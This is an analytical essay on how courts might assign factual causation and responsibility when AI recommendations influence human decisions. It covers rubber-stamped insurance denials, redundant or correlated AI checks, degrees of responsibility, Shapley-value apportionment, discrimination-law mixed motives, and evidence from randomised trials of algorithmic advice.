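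Chanda and colleagues also found that when physicians thought a source supported the AI system's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in only 8 of 23 cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought no source supported it. This difference bears directly on whether a missing review was a cause, but the numbers are small, and writing down an answer first may have helped the physicians resist the system's answer.

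Suppose those rates held for a hospital where a doctor signed a wrong AI recommendation without reading it. If the recommendation cited a source that seemed to support it, a real review would probably have missed the error. A patient who complained only about the missing review would then lose on causation. The missing review matters less when the system's mistake is more convincing. The patient would do better to complain about the output, or about the hospital's decision to use a system that attaches convincing sources to wrong answers.

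### Who should answer for the signature

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. In Elish's account, the human operator protects the technology by absorbing blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. A light on the control panel showed that the signal to close a valve had gone out, but not whether the valve had closed. The valve had stayed open, and much of the blame fell on the operators.

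An insurer might give a clerk eight hours to process 300 denials recommended by an AI system, which leaves her 96 seconds for each. If a real review takes 15 minutes, she has time to review only 32. She signs all 300 anyway, so when a denial turns out to be wrong, the insurer can point to a person who approved it.

But she did sign them. The claimant and the clerk's managers take a signature to mean that somebody has checked, and they may skip an appeal or a second check because of it. She may also be the last person able to stop a wrong denial. And if signers never had to answer for what they signed, they would have less reason to read it. Shaw and Nave's work gives this argument some support. In a third experiment, with 450 people, they offered half the participants a small bonus and told them at once whether each answer was right. Participants rejected 42% of the wrong advice under those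 conditions, up from 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

They still accepted more than half of it, though, even with time to think. The clerk would need another 67 hours to review one day's files, so threatening her with discipline cannot make her review them all.

Halpern's idea of blame as expected responsibility helps compare the clerk's position with her managers'. Suppose everyone at the insurer believes that 2% of the recommended denials are wrong and that a real review would catch half of those. Skipping one review then carries a degree of blame of 0.01. If she spent her whole day on real reviews, she could do 32 and expect to stop about one wrong denial every three days. A manager who sets the same quota for 40 clerks can expect 120 wrong denials a day that real reviews would have stopped.

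The clerk could also refuse to sign the files she has not read, though that might cost her the job. It seems fair to hold her to account for saying that she reviewed a file when she didn't, especially if she had the time or could safely have refused. Most of the responsibility for an impossible quota belongs to whoever set it. Alito's view of rubber-stamping points the same way, since an employer that arranges for its staff to copy an output has in effect chosen to let the output decide. (Colorado now defines meaningful human review by statute, so some employers will have to show more than a signature.)

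Officials and companies are having a similar argument, with much less public evidence, about a 2026 strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. American forces were using a targeting system called Maven. Kahn and colleagues describe reports that it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Newsweek's November article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. All of these could be but-for causes of the strike. Outlook India reports that Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and the public reports do not establish whether an officer approved an AI output without checking it.

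## Several inputs that point the same way

Suppose the woman's insurer buys a wage checker from one company and a document checker from another, and its clerk denies any claim that either system recommends denying. The wage checker uses another worker's pay by mistake, the document checker classifies the woman's genuine dismissal letter as a forgery, and both recommend denial. The clerk denies the claim, which she would have paid if neither system had recommended denial.

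If A₁ and A₂ are the two outputs, each 1 for deny, the clerk's rule is:

D = 1 if A₁ = 1 or A₂ = 1. Otherwise D = 0.

The outputs play the same part in this equation, so every test treats them alike.

| Test | Was each output a cause of the denial? |
|---|---|
| But-for | No |
| Substantial factor, second Restatement | A jury could say yes |
| Multiple sufficient causes, third Restatement | Yes |
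| Material contribution | Unclear |
| NESS | Yes |
| Counterfactual NESS | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2005 | Yes |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 | Part of a cause, with the other output |

The but-for test counts neither output as a cause, because the other would still have produced the denial. NESS counts both, because each output is a sufficient set by itself. The result under the material contribution test is unclear, because Mishcon de Reya describes the test as covering contributions that were not enough alone, and each of these outputs was enough alone.

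Together, the two outputs pass the but-for test, since the clerk would have paid without them. If one company had carelessly built both systems, it could not escape liability by arguing that either mistake alone would have led to the denial. If two companies built them, each can argue that the other's mistake would have led to the denial anyway. The woman also gains nothing by attacking the clerk's harsh rule, because both systems objected and she would have lost even if the insurer had required both objections for a denial.

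An insurer may be wrong when it says that either objection would have been enough for its clerk to deny a claim. Suppose she denies a claim only when she thinks it is more likely invalid than valid. One objection raises her estimate that it is invalid from 20% to 40%, and two raise it to 60%. Each output is then a but-for cause, because she would have paid the claim if either system had not objected. If she instead denied the claim after reading only the wage checker's objection, only that output caused the denial under NESS.

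### Degrees of responsibility in a vote

Each output in the example has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 under Chockler and Halpern's definition, because it becomes decisive only after one other output changes. In any vote where m inputs favour denial and q are enough for it, each of the m has degree 1/(1 + m − q).

| Inputs that favour denial | Number needed | Degree of each |
|---|---|---|
| 6 voters out of 11 | 6 | 1 |
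| 11 voters out of 11 | 6 | 1/6 |
| 3 fraud checks out of 3 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 3 fraud checks out of 3 | 3 | 1 |

Halpern admits that the definition is "naive". It counts how many other inputs must change but ignores the size of those inputs. Suppose 6 points are enough for a denial, an AI score supplies 8 and a clerk's note supplies 3. If the score can be any whole number from 0 to 8, the note has degree 1/2, because a single change to the score would make the note decisive. In Halpern's own version, two voters control blocks of 8 and 3 votes, and the smaller voter's degree would still be 1/2 if that voter had one vote and the other had 1,000.

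Halpern considers several repairs. We could give each input a weight, so that changing an input with a larger weight counts for more. With weights equal to the points, the note's degree of responsibility falls to 1/(1 + 8), or 1/9. Or we could count how many changes to the score would make the note decisive. Three of the score's eight other possible values (3, 4 and 5) would do so, and the note's degree would be 3/8. We could also use the formula 1/2ᵏ, where k is the number of changes needed, so that responsibility falls faster as k grows. Each voter in an 11–0 election would then have a degree of 1/32.

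Halpern cites experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the original formula does. Their later work with Zultan suggested that people also consider how many ways there are to make an input decisive, which favours something like the 3/8 answer.

### Whether extra advisers dilute responsibility

The woman loses the same amount of money whether one system wrongly objects to her claim or ten do. But if ten object and any one objection is enough to deny it, each system's degree of responsibility is 1/10, so an insurer might seem able to make responsibility disappear by adding more checks.

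The effect depends on the rule for combining the outputs. If the insurer requires all ten systems to object, each has degree 1, no matter how many more the insurer adds. The insurer's own degree doesn't decrease under either rule. Its use of the systems as a whole is a but-for cause, since the clerk would have paid without them.

The objection has more force for the companies that sell the systems. A company could use a degree of responsibility of 1/10 to argue that its part was small. The argument gets stranger once we include blame, which Halpern defines as expected responsibility. Suppose a company knows that when its system wrongly objects to a claim, the insurer's other system makes the same mistake 5% of the time. The company's expected degree of responsibility for the wrong denial is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1/2, or 0.975. If both products run on the same model and the other repeats the mistake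 90% of the time, the expected degree falls to 0.55.

So a company could lower its degree of blame by making its product fail whenever a competitor's does, which can't be a sensible reason to excuse it. The calculation treats the other system's mistake as an independent background condition, even though the two mistakes may have the same cause.

### Two products that share a model

Suppose the wage checker and the document checker both send files to the same language model, and the model misreads the woman's name as another worker's. Let M = 1 if the model makes this error. Then:

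A₁ = M and A₂ = M, and D = 1 if A₁ = 1 or A₂ = 1.

Neither output is a but-for cause, because if one changed, the other would still have led to the same decision. The model's error is a but-for cause, because both systems would have recommended payment without it. The error's degree of responsibility is 1, and each output's is 1/2. A claimant who looks only at the two products may conclude that the but-for test doesn't help her, although it identifies the earlier error as a cause.

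She would still need to show that somebody was careless. The model's developer might say that a general-purpose model will misread some names however carefully it is built. The two product companies might have tested for this kind of error and missed it. Or the insurer might have paid for a second check without asking whether it really differed from the first.

The last complaint depends on how often such products fail together. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 tasks in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents ran on the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either did. Giving the second agent a different model weakened the link significantly. Once the models differed, choosing them from different vendors made no further difference. (In a handoff, the first agent's mistake may also lead the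 second astray, so two checks that work side by side might agree in error less often.)

To see what the 90% figure would mean for an insurer, suppose the insurer receives 10,000 valid claims and each product wrongly objects to 500.

| Insurer's rule | Wrong denials if errors are independent | Wrong denials if errors overlap at the 90% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deny if either system objects | 975 | 526 |
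| Deny only if both object | 25 | 474 |

Under the "either" rule, sharing a model helps claimants because the products make their mistakes on the same files. Under the "both" rule, it hurts claimants badly, because the second system should stop 95% of the first system's wrong objections but stops only about 5%.

A claimant under the "both" rule can therefore complain that the insurer should have bought an independent check. Given that the first system wrongly objected, an independent second system would have disagreed 95% of the time, and the clerk would then have paid. That is well above the civil standard of more likely than not. The same complaint fails under the "either" rule because the first objection was enough to deny the claim, whatever the second system did.

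Products can also overlap without using the same model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) treats sharing as a matter of degree, which depends on training data, model family, training methods, the vendor's practices, and the tools and prompts around the model. It also says that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer an independent check on it. Similarly, if the clerk formed her own opinion after reading the two objections, it may be partly their effect rather than a separate third input.

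### How often different models make the same mistake

When different models are wrong, they also give the same wrong answer far more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

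Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. One pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A claimant who suspects that two products share a source may therefore be unable to confirm it from public documents.

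Newer models show the same pattern in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% of them the majority vote was wrong even though some model had the correct answer.

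Researchers sometimes express this overlap as an effective number of independent votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of models and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent models to 1 for identical ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. (*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges.)

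All nine models were wrong on 51 of Kohli's 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Suppose an insurer denied claims by majority vote of a panel like this. On each of the 51 items, five wrong votes would have been enough for a wrong decision, so each model would have a degree of responsibility of 1/5. No single output would pass the but-for test, but a shared flaw would pass if it had caused all nine errors.

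Correlated errors don't prove a shared flaw. Some questions are hard, and Kohli's "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed. Kohli estimates that difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall in the main test, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. Shared flaws could explain much of the rest, but these estimates don't identify one. Manrique and colleagues found that wrong answers often clustered on a tempting wrong option, which might fool a careful person too. A claimant needs to show a particular error that somebody should have prevented, and a correlation across a thousand questions doesn't show what went wrong in her file.

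The amount of overlap also varies by task. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that the errors in three models' trading calls had a correlation of 0.96, making the three calls equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. Spiro found no sign that the models' errors had spread to human forecasters on the same site, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

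*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) gives a contrasting example. When three copies of a task ran on different models, a vote corrected 36 of the 37 failures by a single copy. The models failed in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash returned no hazard codes, while a small Qwen model left one out. The paper calls this weak evidence about correlation because the test covered only seven substances and the failures clustered on a few of them. Still, an insurer with similar test results for its own claims would have some basis for calling its checks independent.

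### One vendor across many employers

When several employers use related models, each rejection can be necessary to the harm rather than redundant. An applicant reaches a recruiter if any employer's system recommends her, so she reaches none only if every system rejects her. Each rejection is then a but-for cause of her reaching no recruiter at all, and has degree of responsibility 1 however many employers there are.

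*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, which scores people on how they play online games. Different employers shared 42 of its models, and an applicant to two positions with the same model would get identical scores. Few people applied to two such positions. But even across different models, 4% of people who applied for ten positions got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study of 108 large American employers without a single common vendor, rejections matched what independent decisions would produce.

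Some people who are rejected everywhere may be poor candidates for those jobs rather than victims of a shared error. Bommasani and colleagues tested about 940 applicants against 495 pymetrics models and found that each applicant would have received a recommendation from at least 52 of them. This suggests that other applications might have succeeded, but it doesn't show that the rejections were wrong.

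Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that shared algorithms exclude fewer people than critics fear. With 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. Once the top candidate at one firm has taken a job, the candidate who came second may come first at the next. They accept that employers lose information by relying on one algorithm when a varied set of equally good ones could correct its mistakes.

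Their argument is about how many people miss out, while a causation claim is about which people do. A shared error could leave the unemployment rate unchanged and still be the reason one applicant has a job and another doesn't. The applicant without a job would have to show that she would have been hired if not for the error, which is hard for the same reasons it is for any screened-out applicant.

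### Mixed reasons in discrimination law

American discrimination cases often involve two reasons for one decision, because an employer accused of bias can usually point to a lawful reason as well. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), an accounting firm declined to make Ann Hopkins a partner. Some partners complained about how she treated staff, and some said she was not feminine enough. The Supreme Court held that once Hopkins proved that her sex had played a motivating part in the decision, the firm could avoid liability only by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway.

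Congress changed the rule in 1991 for claims under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination. An employee now establishes liability by showing that a protected trait was a motivating factor, even if other factors motivated the decision too. If the employer proves it would have made the same decision without considering the trait, that limits the remedy. Other statutes treat the same proof differently.

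| Statute | What the employee must prove | What happens if the decision would have been the same |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (race, colour, religion, sex, national origin) | The trait was a motivating factor | The employer is liable but owes no damages and need not hire, reinstate or promote |
| The reservists' law in *Staub* | Military service was a motivating factor | The employer is not liable |
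| The federal age discrimination law, for private employers | Age was a but-for cause | The claim fails |

Suppose a manager at a delivery company sets a screening system to mark women down, and it rejects Dana. A separate licence checker also rejects her, correctly, because she can't legally drive the company's vans. The biased output is not a but-for cause of her not getting the job. Under Title VII she can still win a ruling that the company discriminated, a limited order against doing it again, and some of her legal costs, but not the job or the wages.

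This seems a better way to handle redundancy than using one causal test to settle everything. The company did something wrong that a court should be able to stop, but Dana lost no wages because of it. The same approach would suit some AI cases outside employment, such as one where a claimant wants a false fraud finding removed from her file even though her policy had lapsed.

An employer can't rely on just any second output, though. Suppose both systems used a model affected by the manager's setting, and Dana did have a licence. The company would have to show what would have happened with the bias removed from both outputs, and the second system's actual rejection of Dana wouldn't prove that.

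The motivating-factor rule applies to claims of deliberate unequal treatment. If nobody meant the system to score women lower, Dana would normally have to claim disparate impact, as Derek Mobley does against Workday.

### Dividing a decision with Shapley values

A court that finds several causes may want to divide the damages among them. Shapley values suit this better than degrees of responsibility because they always add up to 1. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation.

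To calculate Shapley values, we list every order in which the inputs could arrive, add them one at a time, and note which input changes the decision to denial. An input's Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which it makes that change. With two outputs, either of which is enough for denial, the first to arrive changes the decision. Each arrives first in half the orders, so each gets 1/2.

| Inputs that favour denial | Degree of responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
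|---|---|---|
| Two outputs, one needed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Three checks, two needed | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Six votes, six needed | 1 | 1/6 |
| Eleven votes, six needed | 1/6 | 1/11 |

Shapley values also distinguish some inputs that the degree of responsibility treats alike. In the claim that needed 11 points for a denial, all four inputs had degree 1/2. There are 24 possible orders. The AI score and the payment history, worth 6 points each, tip the decision in eight orders apiece, and the 4-point note and the 1-point late form in four apiece. Their shares are therefore 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6. On a loss of £6,000, that is £2,000 for each of the larger inputs and £1,000 for each of the smaller ones. (The late form gets as much as the note, because neither can complete a set of 11 points without the other unless both larger inputs are there.)

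The shares depend on what we count as one input, and the calculation doesn't determine that. Suppose one company sells the insurer one check and another sells it two, all three object, and any one objection is enough. If we count outputs, the second company's share is 2/3, and it could cut that to 1/2 by merging its two checks into one, without changing any recommendation. If we count companies, its share is 1/2 either way. And if all three checks run on one faulty model, we could assign the whole share to the model's error.

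### The framework of Qi, Schölkopf and Jin

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that Shapley values blame whoever contributes more, which may not match what people think fair when they work together. Their own measure compares two ways of running a decision system:

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(φ = 1 | Mᵃ) − P(φ = 1 | Mᵃ′)}

Here a is the action we are judging, such as letting an AI decide the claims it is confident about, and a′ is the alternative, such as leaving every claim to clerks. Mᵃ and Mᵃ′ are the system under each policy, and φ = 1 means the unwanted outcome happens. If the AI policy wrongly decides 7% of claims and clerks alone would wrongly decide 4%, δ is 0.03. If the AI policy makes fewer mistakes than clerks alone, δ is 0.

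They then reduce the figure if the action saves money:

DB(a, a′) = γ(a, a′) × δ(a, a′)

The discount γ is above 0 and at most 1, and depends on the expected cost of a decision under each policy. A discount of 0.8 lowers the insurer's blameworthiness from 0.03 to 0.024. This reduction may be reasonable when the people who bear the mistakes also share the savings, as patients in a public health service might, but it is much less reasonable when the insurer keeps the savings and its claimants bear the wrong denials.

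In the first of two case studies, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. The combined grades had an agreement score of 0.478 with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the paper reports blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478, or 0.522. The paper's formula defines blameworthiness as how many more mistakes the AI policy made than human graders would have. The reported figure instead measures how far the grades were from perfect agreement, which two human graders might also have failed to reach.

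The other case study is about finding pneumonia on chest X-rays. A weak neural network decided the cases it was confident about and flagged the rest for a stronger one standing in for a doctor. The system's F1-score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.831, compared with 0.896 when the stand-in read every image. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin then sorted the system's mistakes by whether the stand-in would also have made them.

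| Type of mistake | Number | Who is responsible in the framework |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor would have been right | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| The doctor would also have been wrong, and the AI did not flag the case | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the flagging |
| The doctor would also have been wrong, and the AI flagged the case | 2 | The doctor |

Under the framework, the AI is responsible for failing to flag the mistakes in the 83 cases, although flagging them would have changed nothing. The missing flags were therefore not but-for causes of those mistakes.

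Qi, Schölkopf and Jin accept that this looks counterintuitive. They argue that responsibility should follow the standard a responsible AI system ought to meet, and that such a system should always allow for the chance that a person would do better. That makes sense as an account of blame. The stand-in would have avoided 73 (47%) of the 156 mistakes the AI did not flag. Nobody could have known beforehand which ones, so each failure to flag carried roughly the same risk. Halpern's idea of expected responsibility would also spread the blame across all 156, at about 0.47 each.

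It doesn't work as an account of causation. If one of the 83 patients sued over the missing flag, the hospital could answer that the doctor would have made the same mistake anyway. A regulator that wanted safer systems could still object to all 156. Nobody can sue the AI, so its share of the responsibility would have to go to a person or company, most likely the one that designed the flagging.

### Why a larger causal share need not mean more blame

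The party that handles most of the cases will often contribute to most of the mistakes. Suppose an AI system reads 9,500 scans and gets 1% wrong, while a tired doctor reads 500 and gets 4% wrong. The system contributes to 95 mistakes and the doctor to 20. If responsibility is divided by causal contribution, the system bears most of it even though it is more accurate than the doctor.

Two companies can also have equal causal shares when one was more careless than the other. The woman's two checkers each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2 and a Shapley value of 1/2. Suppose the wage checker's company never tested its product, while the document checker's company tested carefully and its system made one of the rare mistakes that careful testing misses. The careful company was not negligent and should owe nothing. If the other company owed only its causal share, the woman would recover just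 £3,000 of her £6,000 because the careful company's system made a mistake on the same day.

If both companies were careless and an English court held both liable, it could divide the loss between them under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, according to what is just and equitable given each party's responsibility. Judges consider how blameworthy each party was and how much its conduct contributed. If the wage checker's company had ignored complaints for a year and the other had made a single mistake, the court might make the first pay £4,500 and the second £1,500, even though their outputs played the same part in the denial. But the court can divide the loss only if it accepts that a redundant output can be a cause. If it applied the but-for test strictly to each company, neither would be liable.

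## Proving what the decision would have been

Most of the tests for factual cause depend on what the reviewer would have decided without the output. The examples so far stated that decision as a given, but in a real dispute somebody has to prove it.

The general question is how often outputs of this kind change decisions, and the individual question is whether this output changed this decision. People often answer one when asked the other. The German law professor Gerhard Wagner makes a similar distinction in *Causal AI* (2024). Forward-looking causation is the probability, judged beforehand, that a type of act will cause a type of harm. Backward-looking causation is whether a particular act did cause the harm, given everything the court knows afterwards.

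For an insurer deciding whether to buy a scoring system, it may be enough to know how the system affects decisions in general. A woman whose claim the insurer denied needs to know whether her own claim would have been decided differently without the system. Courts ask this too, but most of the good evidence is about general effects.

### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity, or PN, connects the two questions. It is the chance that the output passes the but-for test, meaning that the decision would have been different without it, given that the output and the decision were both adverse. In *Probabilities of Causation*, the computer scientists Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how much we can learn about PN from a randomised trial.

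Suppose an insurer takes the files for which its system recommends denial and picks half of them at random. Clerks see the recommendation on those files and no recommendation on the others. They deny 60% of the files when they see it and 40% when they don't. If p₁ is the first rate and p₀ the second, then:

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

The lower bound is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.6, or 1/3. The upper bound is 0.6/0.6, or 1.

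The range is wide because nobody ever sees the same clerk decide the same file both ways. The trial would give the same results with any of these three mixes of 100 files:

| What the clerk would do | Mix 1 | Mix 2 | Mix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny with or without the recommendation | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| Deny only with it | 20 | 30 | 60 |
| Deny only without it | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Pay with or without it | 40 | 30 | 0 |
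| PN | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

In Mix 1, a recommendation to deny never leads a clerk to pay. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity, and it makes PN exactly 1/3. Mix 3 is hard to believe in any real office, because the recommendation would have to reverse every decision. Mix 2 is more plausible, because a recommendation to deny might lead some clerks to reread a file and discover that the claim is sound.

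A claimant in a civil case must show a probability of causation above 1/2, so this trial's results alone are not enough. She would also need evidence that the recommendation prevented the denial of more than 10 files in every 100.

Her case is much stronger if clerks deny only 20% of the files when they decide without the recommendation. The lower bound is then (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 2/3, so she meets the "more likely than not" standard however the recommendation affected other files.

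Tian and Pearl note that courts have often used a shortcut, asking whether the exposure more than doubled the risk. The lower bound on PN is 1 − 1/RR, where RR is p₁/p₀, so a ratio above 2 guarantees that PN is above 1/2. The ratio is 1.5 in the first trial and 3 in the second. But a ratio below 2 doesn't prove that PN is below 1/2 unless monotonicity holds. A defendant who relies on a low ratio should therefore have to argue that the output never led anyone to the opposite decision.

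An insurer's ordinary records can't replace the trial. Clerks may deny 60% of the files that the system recommends denying and only 10% of those it recommends paying, but the system probably recommends denying weaker claims, which clerks would deny more often anyway. The trial only compares decisions made with and without a recommendation, while a claimant who complains that the insurer loaded the wrong wages needs to know what clerks do when they see a correct recommendation.

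### How a zero average effect can hide changes

If clerks deny half the files when they have the recommendation and half when they don't, the lower bound on the probability of necessity (PN) is 0 and the upper bound is 1. The recommendation could have changed nothing, or it could have switched 15 files in every 100 from payment to denial and another 15 from denial to payment.

An average can also hide changes by mixing adverse outputs with favourable ones. This happened in the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial risk score that, as noted earlier, had a small overall effect on judges. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) ran the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, and reported it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. A clerk numbered each case as it arrived, and the judge received a printout only if the number was even. The printout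 gave the scores, a recommendation, and the person's age and criminal history. The judge then either required cash bail or released the person on a signed promise to return.

In the first 1,891 cases, the judge chose release on a signature 705 times with the printout and 705 times without it. But Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published figures that separate the cases by what the tool recommended. (Staff in the court clerk's office had calculated the scores for every case, including those where the judge didn't see them.)

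| Tool's recommendation | Cash bail when the judge saw it | Cash bail when the judge did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | 149 of 344 (43.3%) |
| Release on a signature | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | 89 of 599 (14.9%) |
| All cases | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | 238 of 943 (25.2%) |

The judge required cash bail more often after seeing a recommendation for it, and less often after seeing one for release. The two changes almost cancelled out in the bottom row.

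For someone who had to post cash bail after the tool recommended it, PN is at least (0.516 − 0.433)/0.516, or 16%. Given chance variation in a trial of this size, the true minimum could easily be as low as 2% or as high as 28%. If the recommendation never pushed the judge towards release, about five in six of these people would have faced cash bail anyway. The printout also contained facts about the person's record, so the recommendation itself may have caused only part of the effect.

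Imai and colleagues also found tentative signs that the printout made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the tool rated as risky. *Man and machine* concludes from the wider research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Those effects are averages, so the effects on some defendants could still be large.

Another weakness of a trial that shows and hides outputs file by file is that reviewers learn from the outputs they see. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores may start to assess files the way the scoring tool does, even when the score is hidden. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this problem. They report that Imai and colleagues tested for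 this carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

Suppose clerks who have never used the insurer's system deny 40% of the files that it would recommend denying. Clerks who have used it for a year deny 60% when they see the recommendation, and 55% when somebody hides it for a day. For a complaint about one output, the suitable comparison is between 60% and 55%, which gives a minimum PN of 8%. If the complaint is that the insurer should never have deployed the system, comparing 60% with 40% is more suitable, and the minimum PN is 33%. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial that can measure both differences, in which some reviewers always have the system, some never do, and others gain or lose it at different times.

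### Trials of advice from language models

Trials of language models show that a comparison without a proper control group can mislead. Magesh, Martin and colleagues' *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (2026) reports a trial with Colorado's labour department that used real, historical unemployment claims. The AI system suggested topics to pursue with the claimant or employer and drafted the questions. Staff who used it rated it highly, and their work was much better than the work in the historical record. But staff in the trial who had no AI did just as well and took no longer.

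An agency that only compared last year's files with this year's would have credited the system with the whole improvement. A claimant's lawyer could make the same mistake in reverse, by blaming a new system for a rise in denials that would have happened without it. (The system helped staff gather facts and did not recommend decisions, so the trial doesn't show how a "deny" on the screen would affect them.)

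*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports another recent trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with a language model that commented on their notes and 51 to work without it. They randomised officers rather than patients because an officer could not realistically forget the model's advice between one patient and the next.

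The advice changed what the officers wrote. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits, and the trial found no loss of safety. The odds that the experts judged a treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the model. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not significant after adjustment for clinic and officer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network, found that clinicians with a similar tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

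So advice can change decisions without measurably changing patients' health, though the trial had too few failures to rule out a small effect.

Wrong advice clearly affected decisions in a trial with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps in Los Angeles. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave them 45 multiple-choice questions. Some caseworkers saw no suggestions, while others saw suggestions generated by language models, and the researchers fixed in advance whether each suggestion would be right or wrong. On questions where some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those who saw none were right 38% of the time. A wrong suggestion lowered that by about 18 percentage points, and a right one raised it by about 35. These were hard test questions with no client waiting for the answer, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real cases.

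### Testimony, earlier judgments and logs

The clerk's own account of whether a score changed her mind calls for caution, because loyalty to her employer and hindsight could distort it. These trials also show that people's opinions of advice are a poor guide to how it affected their decisions.

In Gosciak and colleagues' trial, the chatbot's actual accuracy had a correlation of only 0.04 with how accurate caseworkers thought it was. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a charitable donation with a chatbot, with another person or with nobody before deciding. They found the chatbots more convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. (As in the bail trial, increases for some people may have offset decreases for others.) A clerk may sincerely testify that she found the score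 very persuasive, even if she would have denied the claim without it.

A judgment the reviewer records before seeing the output is much better evidence. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, collected such judgments at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, received a language model's comments, and then wrote a second plan. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients, the diagnoses for 41% and the tests for 33%. A physician treated every patient independently of both plans.

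If the insurer's clerk had typed "pay" at 10.00, seen the score of 78 at 10.05 and denied the claim at 10.14, the woman would have close to the best possible evidence that the clerk would have paid without the score. It would still not be conclusive, because people also change their minds when they look again. The Kano study does not rule this out, because it had no group that wrote a second plan without the model's comments.

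A trial at a large machine-learning conference did have a control group. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, in which a language model commented on some of the peer reviews that researchers had already submitted. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received comments and 9.4% of those in the control group.

If the two groups are comparable, the PN for a revision that followed comments is at least (26.6 − 9.4)/26.6, or 65%. They aren't quite comparable, because the model didn't comment on some well-written reports. Counting every report that the researchers had selected for comments, whether or not it received any, lowers the minimum to about 58%. Either way, a revision that followed comments was more likely than not due to them, but a sizeable minority of these revisions may have happened anyway.

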